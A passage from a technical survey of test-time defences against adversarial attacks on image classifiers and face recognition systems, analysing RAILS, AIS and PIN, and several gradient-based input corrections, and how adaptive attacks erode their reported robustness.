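No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to evolve transformation sequences as a test-time defence, and the survey by Dong and colleagues lists none. Recent studies use evolutionary search for other purposes. *NERO-Net* (2026) evolves network architectures, and IGAff, another system in the survey, evolves geometrically distorted images to add to the training data. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) evolves inputs to an image generator until the generated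 images fool a classifier.

The closest later search for a defence, by Sitawarin and colleagues in 2022, used Bayesian optimisation rather than an evolutionary algorithm. They wanted to build the strongest possible defence from random image operations before attacking it. Their system makes several randomly transformed copies of each image and averages the classifier's predictions on them, so the label depends on the transformed images. They had to tune how often and how strongly to apply each of 33 kinds of operation, which made a grid search impractical. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to past evaluations to decide which settings to try next.

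The search scored each candidate defence by its accuracy under their new attack, so it optimised directly for robustness. Each evaluation required training a network and attacking it, and they had to shorten both steps to keep the computation manageable. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, the tuned defence had 70.8% robust accuracy under a standard attack that averages gradients over the random choices, but only 6.3% under the full version of the new attack. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under the standard attack and 29.9% under the full new attack.

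## RAILS: evolving labelled examples around the test input

RAILS (Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System) evolves labelled images rather than image operations, and it runs a new search for every image it classifies. It starts from training images that resemble the test image, breeds new images that resemble it more closely, and chooses the label by a vote among the most similar of these.

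RAILS imitates B cells, the immune cells that copy themselves with mutations until some bind well to a foreign substance, or antigen. The test image corresponds to the antigen and the labelled images to the B cells. According to the University of Michigan press release *Immune to hacks* (2022), engineers, biologists and mathematicians designed the system together after studying how mouse B cells respond to an antigen.

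### The algorithm

The team published a first version in December 2020 and a revised one in 2021. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*, a short workshop paper from the same team, describe the algorithm most compactly. Write h(x) for the activations of one hidden layer of the classifier when it receives the image x. The fitness function, called affinity, is the negative distance between a labelled example z and the received image x′ in that layer:

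A(z, x′) = −‖h(z) − h(x′)‖₂

The highest possible affinity is zero. The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Sensing. An outlier detector scores how suspicious the image looks. This score has no effect on the prediction.
2. Flocking. For each of the C classes, RAILS finds the k training images with the highest affinity. Every class contributes the same number, so none starts with a majority.
3. Expansion. RAILS copies each of these kC images T/(kC) times and mutates the copies, which gives a population of T. Each copy keeps its label.
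4. Selection. RAILS draws a first parent z with probability exp(A(z, x′)/τ) / Σ exp(A(z_j, x′)/τ), where the sum runs over the whole population. The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly this favours the closest examples. It draws the second parent in the same way, but only from the first parent's class.
5. Crossover and mutation. The child takes each pixel at random from one parent or the other. Mutation, which occurs with probability ρ, adds random noise of between δ_min and δ_max in either direction, and RAILS clips the result to valid pixel values. The child inherits its parents' label. T children make up the next generation.
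6. Vote. After G generations, the 5% of examples with the highest affinity vote, and the majority label is the prediction. If the defender uses several hidden layers, RAILS runs a separate search in each and pools the votes.

The 2020 version of *RAILS* used T = 1,000 and G = 50, so 50 examples voted in each layer. RAILS can also store the best 25% as "memory" to start later searches against similar attacks, but Wang and colleagues did not use this feature in their experiments.

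The crossover rule in the 2021 version of *RAILS* probably contains a mistake. It takes each pixel from a parent with probability proportional to that parent's affinity. Since affinities are negative distances, this favours the parent that is further away. With parents at distances of 1 and 3, the further one would supply three quarters of the pixels. The selection probabilities from step 4 would favour the nearer parent, which is presumably what the team intended.

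### How selection changes the vote

The classes compete for places in a single population, so their shares change from one generation to the next. Suppose there are two classes in equal numbers, with every example of class A at distance 1 from the received image and every example of class B at distance 2. If crossover and mutation left these distances unchanged, each generation would multiply the ratio of A to B by e^(1/τ). After G generations, the expected share of class A would be about

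1 / (1 + e^(−G/τ)).

With τ = 1, class A would have 73% of the population after one generation and over 99% after five. With τ = 10, it would take 50 generations to reach the same share.

Selection alone therefore turns a small difference in distance into a nearly unanimous vote, but the winner is still class A, which was closer at the start. Another class can win only if crossover and mutation bring it closer to the received image than class A. For example, one training picture of a cat may match the received image in its background and another in the animal's pose, and a child that combines them could be closer than either parent. A class with many such combinations can overtake one that started closer.

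The search also depends on a good starting population. When Wang and colleagues started it from the neighbours of a different test image, affinity stayed low and the algorithm stopped early without a solution.

### Moving the examples instead of the input

RAILS moves labelled examples towards the received image and leaves the image unchanged, whereas the defender in the six-coordinate example moved the image towards a clean exemplar and then classified it with the static model. The candidates carry labels from the start, so RAILS never uses the output layer of the model that the attacker has fooled. It also cannot push the image deeper into the wrong class, as a search for higher confidence can. Because examples from every class compete, the defender does not have to choose a target class before the search begins.

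However, RAILS passes labels on without checking that they still fit. The fitness function rewards only closeness to the received image, and nothing limits how far an example may drift from its original training images. Each mutation can change a pixel by up to δ_max, and clipping only keeps the pixel value valid. After enough generations, an image labelled "cat" could be nearly identical to an attacked picture of a dog. If the search were perfect, examples of every class would match the received image exactly, all affinities would be zero, and the vote could not distinguish between classes.

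A weak optimiser may therefore be an advantage. The distance between hidden activations is differentiable, so a defender could move the examples by gradient descent, but this would probably find small changes that bring the cats close to the test input as easily as the dogs. Crossover between real images of the same class is a more limited way to move examples closer, and the resulting images are more likely to match their labels.

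RAILS also assumes that the attacked image stays close to its true class in the hidden layer, even though the activations h come from the network under attack. If the perturbation has moved an image of a cat closer to the dogs in that layer, the dog examples start with an advantage and selection increases it. RAILS can therefore only help if attacks on the output layer disturb the hidden layers less. This seems to happen with some images. The University of Michigan describes a chicken and an ostrich that had been mistaken for a cat and a horse, and RAILS correctly identified both as birds.

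### Accuracy under PGD

The abstract of the 2021 RAILS paper claims higher robust accuracy than deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) under PGD, the most damaging of the eight attacks the team tried. The claimed gains are at least 5.62 percentage points on MNIST, 12.5 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 10.32 on CIFAR-10 and 8.39 on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). DkNN is an older defence that also compares the received image with training images in hidden layers and takes a vote, but it does not evolve new examples.

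Wang and colleagues report full results for the first three datasets, with a perturbation budget of 60/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static model | 99.16% | 1.01% |
| MNIST | DkNN | 97.99% | 71.05% |
| MNIST | RAILS | 97.95% | 76.67% |
| SVHN | Static model | 94.55% | 1.66% |
| SVHN | DkNN | 93.18% | 35.7% |
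| SVHN | RAILS | 90.62% | 48.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Static model | 87.26% | 32.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 86.63% | 41.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAILS | 82% | 52.01% |

On MNIST and SVHN, most of the improvement over the static model comes from comparing images in hidden layers, which DkNN already does. DkNN improves on the static model by 70 points on MNIST and 34 on SVHN, and RAILS adds another 5.6 and 12.6 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the gain from DkNN and the further gain from RAILS are about equal.

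Wang and colleagues write that RAILS achieves this "without appreciable loss" of clean accuracy. That is true on MNIST, but RAILS's clean accuracy is 2.6 points below DkNN's on SVHN and 4.6 points below it on CIFAR-10. RAILS classifies more images correctly overall than DkNN only if at least 17% of them are attacked on SVHN, or 31% on CIFAR-10. Skipping the evolutionary search for images that pass the sensing step might avoid some of this loss, but attackers could then try to bypass the search by crafting images that pass that step.

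The baseline CIFAR-10 network kept 32.57% accuracy under attack, which is unusually high. A strong PGD attack at 8/255 normally reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to near zero, as happened with the SVHN network. Either the attack was weaker or the network was already partly robust, so comparing the CIFAR-10 figures directly with those of other defences would be unwise.

### What evolution adds, and what it takes

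The team tested RAILS with and without evolution. The attacker computed perturbations on VGG16, a standard image classifier, and the defender then applied RAILS. Robust accuracy was 59.2% with the full system and 55.65% without evolution. The evolutionary search, which takes the most computation of any part of RAILS, therefore added 3.55 percentage points.

The 2021 paper varies the population size but has no table for the number of generations. This omission matters because computation grows in proportion to the number of generations, and most of the 3.55 points may come from the first few. More generations might even do harm if examples drift so far that their labels become unreliable.

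Other design choices seem to matter at least as much as evolving the examples. The 2020 version of RAILS already evolved its examples but gained only 4.74 points over DkNN on CIFAR-10, less than half the later version's gain.

The team also compared learning curves, which track how affinity changes over time. In both the mouse cells and RAILS, affinity fell slightly, then rose steadily. Wang and colleagues conclude that RAILS "captures key properties of the immune system". Alfred Hero, a project leader, went further in the press release and called the curves "exactly the same". Their similarity supports the biological analogy, but it is not evidence of robustness, because an example can move closer to the received image whether or not its label is right.

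Each generation requires T forward passes up to the chosen hidden layer and no backward passes. With the 2020 settings, a full search makes 50,000 of these partial passes per image and layer. The 2021 paper reports a runtime of under 0.1 seconds per image. A full search at that speed would process more than 500,000 examples a second, which would be hard with a network as large as VGG16. The timed runs probably used fewer generations or stopped early, which the 2020 version already allowed. The University of Michigan says the team next wants to cut the response time from milliseconds to microseconds.

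### Attacks on the hidden layers

Several members of the RAILS team also developed an attack on the kind of neighbour search that RAILS relies on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, start from the problem that choosing nearest neighbours has no usable gradient. They replace it with a smooth score. For each class c, let S_c be the exponential of the average similarity between the attacked image and its K nearest training images of that class, measured in a hidden layer. The attack then uses PGD to maximise

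−log(S_y / Σ S_c),

where y is the true class and the sum runs over all classes. This moves the image away from its own class and towards the others in the hidden layer, whatever happens at the output.

They tested the attack on DkNN, using a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked with a budget of 4/255. The table shows DkNN's accuracy under ASK and two earlier attacks on neighbour search, all at a budget of 8/255. Similarity here is measured by Euclidean distance, as in RAILS.

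| Layers that DkNN compares | DkNN attack | AdvKnn | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 54.45% | 56.55% | 32.21% |
| Fourth block | 49.15% | 53.9% | 34.46% |
| Both | 54.65% | 57.15% | 39.26% |

Accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower under ASK than under the stronger of the two earlier attacks, depending on the layers. Keeping the choice of layers secret gave little protection. In a test with cosine similarity, DkNN compared images in the fourth block only. Its accuracy was 36.7% when the attacker targeted that block and 37.1% when the attacker targeted both blocks.

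ASK fails mainly on images well inside their own class. Before the attack, the 50 nearest neighbours all had the same label for 87% of the images on which it failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded. If the same pattern holds for RAILS, evolution is least needed for the images that RAILS classifies most reliably.

RAILS should resist this attack somewhat better than DkNN because it always starts with k images from each class, including the right one. In DkNN, an attacker can fill the list of neighbours with images from the wrong classes. ASK can still give the wrong class an initial advantage in RAILS, which the evolved examples of the right class would then have to overcome.

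The 2021 RAILS experiments include the ASK attack, but it targets only the flocking step. None of the team's attacks appears to have been computed through the evolutionary step. In the ablation, the attacker computed perturbations on VGG16 alone, so that test was a transfer attack. An attack on the whole system would have to handle its random draws and abrupt selections, but standard approximations exist for these. Until someone tries this, the robust accuracy of RAILS under an adaptive attack is unknown and may be well below the published figures.

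No independent test of RAILS seems to have been published, and the available results all come from the Michigan team.

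## Evolving noise-removal strategies for face recognition

RAILS classifies by a vote among labelled examples, so it needs training images of every class it may have to predict. Face recognition systems rarely have them, because most of the people they compare were not in the training data. In *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead correct the image, using an artificial immune system (AIS) that selects for each face which components of the image to keep and which to discard as likely noise.

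AIS comes closer than any other published system to evolving a correction for each input, but it searches only during training. When it receives a new face, a trained network picks the correction in a single pass. Croce and colleagues distinguish test-time defences that optimise a loss for each input from those that only condition their computation on the input, and AIS is of the second kind.

### Recognition without a fixed list of classes

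A face recognition model F turns an image x into a feature vector F(x). To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine similarity of their feature vectors and compares it with a threshold. The system can wrongly reject two photographs of the same person, which attackers call dodging, or wrongly accept photographs of two different people as a match, which they call impersonation.

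Raising the threshold makes one mistake less common and the other more common. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes occur at the same rate. A lower EER is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. Above 50%, photographs of the same person tend to look less alike to the model than photographs of different people.

Correction is harder in face recognition than in ordinary classification because the defender has no class to aim for. The defender has to bring the feature vector back near its original position, for someone the model may never have seen. Small details of the face also matter, so heavy smoothing harms recognition.

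Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured this damage with principal component analysis (PCA) in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*. PCA finds the directions in pixel space along which a collection of faces varies most. Each direction, or eigenvector, is a face-like image, and adding weighted eigenvectors to the average face approximates any particular face. Keeping only the first few eigenvectors removes both noise and detail. The table shows the EER on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs, with PGD computed on the recognition model alone.

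| Eigenvectors kept | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.44% | 99.71% |
| First 2,000 | 0.53% | 93.45% |
| First 200 | 9.06% | 22.93% |

The 2022 paper's own system, perturbation inactivation (PIN), is designed to avoid this trade-off by choosing different eigenvectors for each face. AIS is its successor, developed by some of the same researchers.

### Antibodies and affinity

An antibody in AIS is a set of eigenvectors to keep. If the columns of E are the chosen eigenvectors and x̄ is the average face, the corrected image is

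x_recon = E Eᵀ(x′ − x̄) + x̄.

AIS works on greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 values) and chooses from the 1,500 eigenvectors that account for the most variation. This gives 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible antibodies, a number with more than 450 digits.

The fitness function, again called affinity, is

s(a) = 8 · cos(F(x_recon), F(x)) − ‖x_recon − x‖₂ − 0.003 · |a|,

where |a| is the number of eigenvectors kept. The first term rewards features close to those of the clean face, the second rewards similar pixels, and the third favours small antibodies. Dropping 600 eigenvectors gains as much affinity as raising the cosine similarity by 0.225.

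Computing affinity requires the clean image x, but not the identity of the person in it. The defender has clean images in training, where AIS creates the attacked versions itself. At test time x is unavailable, so AIS cannot score antibodies, and affinity cannot serve as the proxy objective that a test-time search would need.

The pixel term shows what a good antibody does. Along eigenvector i, let cᵢ be the component of the clean face (after subtracting the average) and nᵢ the component of the attacker's noise. Since eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, the error splits into separate parts:

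‖x_recon − x‖² = Σ nᵢ² over the kept eigenvectors + Σ cᵢ² over the dropped ones.

The defender should keep the eigenvectors along which the face is stronger than the noise. If cᵢ = 5 and nᵢ = 1, keeping the eigenvector adds 1 to the squared error and dropping it adds 25. If cᵢ = 0.5 and nᵢ = 2, keeping it adds 4 and dropping it adds 0.25. But the defender can observe only the sum cᵢ + nᵢ in a received image, so the network has to estimate how much of that sum is face and how much is noise.

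The search is easier than the 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible selections of eigenvectors suggest. A defender who had the clean image and cared only about pixels could judge each eigenvector separately. The penalty on |a| affects how many to keep, but not their ranking. Only the feature similarity makes the choices depend on one another.

### Cloning, mutation, selection and memory

AIS contains two trained parts and a memory. The "antigen analyser" H, a standard ResNet-18 image network, summarises the received face in a vector fₙ of 512 numbers. The memory modifies this vector, and a single layer, the "antibody generator", then turns it into 1,500 probabilities pᵢ, one for each eigenvector. The recognition model, ArcFace, stays fixed. One training step on one face goes as follows.

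1. Attack. AIS perturbs a clean face with the single-step attack FGSM, aimed at a slowly updated copy of the defence together with ArcFace.
2. Cloning. The network computes the probabilities for the attacked face, and AIS draws k = 10 antibodies from them. Each antibody includes eigenvector i with probability pᵢ.
3. Mutation. There is no separate mutation operator. Mutations are the differences that arise between the 10 draws, and their average rate is (1/1500) Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). Probabilities near 0 or 1 give almost identical clones, while probabilities near 0.5 give very different ones.
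4. Selection. AIS computes the affinity of each clone and the mean s₀ of all ten. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the better clones more likely:

θ ← θ + (φ/k) Σ (s(aⱼ) − s₀) ∇l(aⱼ),

where l(aⱼ) is the probability of drawing clone aⱼ and φ is the learning rate.

Suppose there are only two clones, which differ in a single eigenvector whose probability is 0.5. The clone that includes it has an affinity of 6 and the other has 5. Their weights in the sum are +0.5 and −0.5, so their effects on the shared eigenvectors cancel out, and the update raises only the probability of the eigenvector they don't share.

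The memory holds 128 vectors mᵢ that record patterns of noise. AIS compares fₙ with each of them and passes on a weighted sum:

f̂ = Σ rᵢ mᵢ, with rᵢ = cos(mᵢ, fₙ).

During training, the most similar vector also moves slightly towards fₙ, becoming 0.999 mᵢ + 0.001 fₙ. The memory stores descriptions of noise and serves as one more layer of the network, whereas in most clonal selection algorithms it stores successful antibodies.

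Training ran for 300,000 steps on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each step used four faces and 10 clones per face, for a total of about 12 million affinity evaluations. The first 50,000 steps used only clean images, and the average antibody grew from 750 eigenvectors to about 1,100 as the network learned to reproduce faces. After the attacks began, the average antibody shrank to about 500. The mutation rate fell towards zero, so by the end the network was drawing nearly the same antibody for a given face every time.

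It is debatable whether this counts as evolution, because no antibody survives from one step to the next and there is no crossover. The label has some basis, since CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, also draws candidates from a distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. However, AIS differs from PIN more in its biological vocabulary than in its search. PIN trains its selection network with essentially the same update, which Ren and colleagues called a policy gradient in 2022, a method from reinforcement learning.

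### Results when the attacker ignores the defence

For the main tests, Ren and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of photographs from LFW. In half of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. They attacked one image in each pair with noise whose overall size (ℓ₂ norm) was 4% of the image's. The table compares AIS with PIN and two of the seven other baselines, MagNet and feature denoising. MagNet reconstructs images with a trained network, and feature denoising retrains the recognition model on attacked images.

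| Defence | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% |
| MagNet | 1.51% | 7.86% | 14.48% | 46.04% |
| Feature denoising | 0.93% | 20.33% | 28.87% | 31.29% |
| PIN | 1.95% | 6.15% | 7.86% | 29.77% |
| AIS | 1.01% | 4.46% | 5.01% | 14.19% |

AIS had half the error of PIN under PGD and on clean faces, although its error on clean faces was still more than twice that of the undefended model. On MegaFace, a second dataset, the error under PGD was 33.37% with PIN and 18.63% with AIS, but the two methods were almost equal under DeepFool. AIS also worked without retraining when placed in front of MobiFace, a smaller recognition model, where it lowered the error under PGD from 99.19% to 24.82%.

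The paper calls these white-box attacks, but they are effectively transfer attacks. PIN's figures are identical to those the 2022 paper gives for "offline" attacks, which an attacker computes on the recognition model before the defence exists.

The result was less clear on TALFW, a ready-made set of LFW images perturbed with DFANet, a transfer attack designed for face recognition. The EER was 39.71% without a defence, 21.95% with PIN and 20.43% with AIS. In 2022, however, PIN with ArcFace reduced the EER on the same set from 42.5% to 12.1%. The later paper does not explain the difference. If the earlier figure is right, AIS performs worse on this test than PIN did in 2022.

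Both systems depend on input faces resembling those used to compute the eigenvectors. AIS failed on several heads turned to the side and on a partly covered face. Ren and colleagues attribute the failures on turned heads to CelebA's mostly frontal photographs. This problem can be large. On a collection that includes profile views, PIN raised the error on clean images from 3.29% to 20.28%.

Because the output is an ordinary image, a defender can pass it to a recognition service without access to the service's weights. On TALFW, PIN lowered the EER of Amazon's commercial service from 31.87% to 5.77%.

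Neither paper reports the time per image. A correction takes one pass through a small network and two matrix multiplications, so it should be far quicker than RAILS.

### Where the improvement comes from

Ren and colleagues retrained AIS once without its memory and once without the training attacks. The EER under PGD rose from 14.19% to 22.41% without the memory and to 40.60% without the attacks. The error on clean images hardly changed in either case.

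No experiment removed the evolutionary part of AIS. The closest one varied the number of clones, and tripling it from 10 to 30 lowered the PGD error by only 0.2 points. The comparison with PIN is more informative. PIN uses practically the same sampled search, so the search cannot explain why AIS does so much better. The training attacks, the memory, the feature term in the affinity and the different training data are all more likely causes.

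A proper ablation would replace the yes-or-no choice of eigenvectors with weights between 0 and 1. The corrected image would then be a differentiable function of the network's output, so gradient descent could train the whole system. If the results were the same, the sampled clones would be unnecessary.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Projection removes noise well when the attacker does not expect it. Random noise spreads evenly over all 12,544 directions, and an antibody with 500 eigenvectors reduces the noise to about a fifth of its original size. But an attacker who knows which directions survive can put all the noise there, and the projection will remove none of it. With the fixed 200-eigenvector filter, PGD error rose from 22.93% to 93.18% once the attack took the filter into account.

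The adaptive attack on AIS uses this idea in a weak form. While computing the perturbation, it projects the face onto all 1,500 eigenvectors that AIS might choose, so the attacker wastes no noise on directions that AIS always discards. The attack does not model the network that chooses among the 1,500, so AIS still removes about two thirds of those directions when it corrects the image.

For PIN, the attack in the 2022 experiments targeted the complete defence. The random choice of eigenvectors has no usable gradient, so the attack replaced it with a differentiable version (reparameterisation) and followed gradients through the selection network, the projection and ArcFace together. The table shows the EER on LFW for both systems.

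| Attack | AIS, unaware attacker | AIS, fixed projection | PIN, unaware attacker | PIN, full defence attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.46% | 10.76% | 6.15% | 14.51% |
| DeepFool | 5.01% | 24.92% | 7.86% | 34.66% |
| PGD | 14.19% | 38.68% | 29.77% | 63.32% |
| PGD, 100 steps | not tested | not tested | not tested | 88.37% |

Using BPDA instead of reparameterisation raised PIN's PGD error slightly further, from 63.32% to 68.19%. Giving PGD 100 steps raised the error by more, and PIN then offered very little protection.

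AIS has the same structure as PIN, from the selection network to the projection, so the full attack should carry over with few changes. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on AIS. The 38.68% figure is therefore best read as a lower limit on the error a determined attacker could cause, which may be much higher.

Ren and colleagues interpret their adaptive test more favourably. They point out that AIS still beats most of the other defences, but they compare it with results for attackers who were unaware of those defences. Even in that comparison, PIN and feature denoising have lower PGD errors than AIS. They also observe that the adaptive perturbations do less harm to an undefended model, with an EER of 54.86% instead of 99.71%, and treat this as a drawback for the attacker, but it doesn't matter to an attacker facing the defended system.

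Tailoring the antibody to each face may not add much secrecy either. By the end of training, two antibodies differed in about 200 eigenvectors on average. If each contains about 500, then about 100 are unique to each and they share the other 400. An attacker without access to the selection network could identify the shared eigenvectors from a few dozen faces and confine the noise to them.

Attackers who can only query the system seem to have a harder time. One test used an evolutionary attack, which starts with an image that fools the system and gradually brings it closer to the clean face, guided only by the system's decisions. In a dodging attack on LFW, the mean squared difference from the clean face after 10,000 steps was 0.000089 without a defence, 0.031 with PIN and 0.047 with AIS. On MegaFace, AIS did only slightly better than PIN.

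AIS correctly recognised 98.4% of faces with printed stickers on the forehead, compared with 25.6% without a defence. The baseline figures again match the 2022 results for attackers unaware of the defence. When the attacker designed the sticker with the defence in mind, PIN's error rose from 2.4% to 7.2% and MagNet's from 4.1% to 34.9%.

### Other candidates for an evolved correction

No other paper, thesis or student project appears to run a genetic search for a correction to each received input. A possible exception is a 2023 conference paper cited in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026). The 2023 paper's title combines JPEG compression with a one-pixel attack as a defence, and one-pixel attacks usually rely on differential evolution, a form of evolutionary search. But the title also mentions dataset security, which suggests protecting stored images rather than correcting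 received ones.

A recent gradient-based method could be adapted to use evolutionary search with little effort. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) assumes a detector has already identified an image as attacked. The method then attacks the image again, lowering the network's confidence in its current label until the label changes, and returns the new label.

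The detector indicates that the current label is wrong, information that a confidence objective normally lacks. With two classes, the correct label must then be the other one. With more classes, the method depends on the right class being the first one the image reaches. This is plausible when the original attack made the smallest change that would fool the network, because the image then lies just across the boundary from its true class. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that images further from the boundary are harder to correct.

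The method was tested on three image datasets and seven attacks, with 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination. It recovered the right label for 91.1% to 100% of them. These rates assume a perfect detector. Since the method always changes the label, every false alarm on a correctly classified image would produce an error.

In principle, any attack can drive the correction, even a black-box one. Dong and colleagues describe POBA-GA, a genetic attack that balances the effect of a perturbation against its size. Starting POBA-GA from a detected image would give a true genetic search for an input correction. There is little reason to expect better results, though. Morimoto and colleagues tried three gradient attacks for the correction, and their success rates differed by at most 3.4 points for any given dataset and original attack.

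Evolutionary search may suit text better than images, because words are discrete and a sentence has no pixel-like gradient to follow. Attackers already use it to find word substitutions that preserve a sentence's meaning. The defense RS&V makes several copies of a sentence, randomly replaces words with synonyms, and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. The copies form a population, but RS&V has no fitness function, so it doesn't need a proxy for the correct label. A genetic version would need such a proxy before selection could improve on random sampling.

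## Correcting inputs with gradients, and what re-evaluation found

Only their own developers appear to have attacked RAILS and AIS. Outside researchers have attacked gradient-based corrections, most importantly in 2022, when Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defences with full knowledge of how each one worked. Seven of the nine correct the input, and the table shows robust accuracy for four of these on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

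| Correction | What it optimises | Gradient steps | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Contrastive loss, lowered | 40 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Hedge defence | Loss over all classes, raised | 20 | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Confidence in the predicted label, raised | 2 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Disagreement between two views, lowered | 5, for each of 11 budgets | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

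The last column gives the static model's accuracy, the baseline for each correction. Three of the corrections start from networks that had adversarial training, which means they were trained on attacked images. Such networks keep around 60% accuracy on their own, and none of the three corrections improved on that. Shi and colleagues started from a network without adversarial training and gained 3.7 points.

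### Contrastive consistency

Mao and colleagues solve

minimise L_con(t₁(x′ + d), t₂(x′ + d)) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε_d,

where t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations such as crops, and L_con is the contrastive loss from their auxiliary network, which compares versions of the same picture with versions of different pictures. The defence takes 40 PGD steps on this loss and passes the result to the static model.

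In the original evaluation, Mao and colleagues computed attacks on the static model and transferred them to the defended one. Accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD and 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack did the least damage, although it should have done the most, since it is a suite of four attacks that researchers use as the standard test for static models.

Croce and colleagues instead attacked the complete defence with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Gradients through 40 nested optimisation steps are hard to use, so they relied on BPDA, which usually treats such a correction as if it left the image unchanged. They handled the random augmentations with expectation over transformation (EOT), which here averaged the attacker's gradients over 16 runs of the defence. Robust accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the static model. It fell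 to 56.4% when they fixed the random choices, so about two points of the remaining accuracy came from randomness.

The re-evaluation used batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics processor, which may have hurt the defence. However, accuracy under its transferred AutoAttack was 67.0%, close to the original 67.79%, so the smaller batch probably made little difference.

The batch also matters because, in the released code, the "different pictures" in the contrastive loss come from the same batch as the image, so an attacker who perturbs the whole batch controls them too. Croce and colleagues therefore built a version with separate comparison pictures that the attacker could not see. This should have favoured the defender, but the correction gave no improvement over the static model, even under a transfer attack.

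### Why AutoAttack produced such high figures

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model or when the model already misclassifies the clean image. This makes no difference when the same model is attacked and tested, but it matters a great deal in a transfer test. If the attack fails against the static model on 59% of the images, AutoAttack returns those images unperturbed, and classifying them correctly counts towards the defence's measured robustness.

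The failed perturbations would have been useful to the attacker, because an attack that fails on the static model may still move the image almost to the decision boundary, and a correction can then push it over. AutoAttack also isn't designed to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label once the label has changed, so the images it successfully perturbs may lie just across the boundary, where a small correction is enough to bring them back.

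Croce and colleagues measured the difference by transferring each image's highest-loss perturbation, whether or not it had succeeded. The table includes SODEF, a defence that changes the network's internal computation rather than the input.

| Defence | Static model | Default output transferred | Highest-loss perturbations transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
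| Hedge defence | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| SODEF | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |

The default setting added 3 to 9 points and accounted for SODEF's entire apparent gain. The two input corrections still looked 3 to 5 points better than their static models, and this gap disappeared only when the attacker took the correction into account.

### Hedge defence

Wu and colleagues proposed hedge defence in 2021, in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense*. It solves

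maximise Σₖ L(f(x′ + d), k) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ 8/255,

where the sum runs over all K classes and L is the cross-entropy loss, −log pₖ for a class with probability pₖ. It takes 20 PGD steps of size 4/255 from a random starting point. The idea is that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients. The correction should therefore easily reduce confidence in a wrong label and hardly affect a right one.

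The algebra gives some reason for doubt. Differentiating the sum shows that each step pushes the score of class j with a weight of K·pⱼ − 1. With ten classes, the correction raises the score of every class whose probability is above 10% and lowers the others. If the model gives an attacked picture of a cat 95% for "dog", only "dog" has a positive weight (8.5), so the step tends to reinforce the mistake. If the model gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", the weights are 4 and 3. The step then pushes both scores up, and "cat" can overtake "dog" if its score responds more strongly to changes in the pixels.

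Hedge defence should therefore work best on networks that are less confident in their predictions, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones. It would fail in the six-coordinate example because, with two classes and a linear score, the summed loss depends only on |s| and increases with |s|, so maximising the loss repeats the attack.

Wu and colleagues mainly tested transfer attacks and found gains of 2 to 4 points. They also tried an attack on the full defence, but it ignored the random starting point. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations through a five-step version of the hedge defence, with BPDA and four EOT runs, and then tested them on the full 20-step version, using three static models and 1,000 images.

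| Static model alone | Hedge defence, transfer attack only | Hedge defence, worse of transfer and adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The two-point loss on the strongest model is only 20 images, and there is no loss on the other two, so the safest interpretation is that hedge defence has no effect against an informed attacker.

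A correction can do harm, though, because it changes the image. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and hedge defence may then change it by up to another 8/255. The static model therefore classifies an image that can be 16/255 away from the clean one. An attacker who can predict the correction can use it to move the image beyond the original 8/255 limit.

### Anti-adversary

The anti-adversary defence of Alfarra and colleagues takes the static model's prediction ŷ for the received image and solves

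minimise L(f(x′ + d), ŷ) over d

with two gradient steps.

This only raises confidence in the label the static model has already chosen, so it cannot move the decision boundary. Once the probability of that label passes one half, no other class can overtake it. Croce and colleagues occasionally saw labels change, but they attributed this to numerical error, and the changes disappeared when they made the steps smaller.

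The corrected classifier thus gives practically the same label as the static model to every input. Robust accuracy depends only on those labels, because an attack succeeds if any image within the budget gets the wrong one. So the true robust accuracy has to be the same with and without the correction, and any measured difference means the attack failed to find perturbations that exist.

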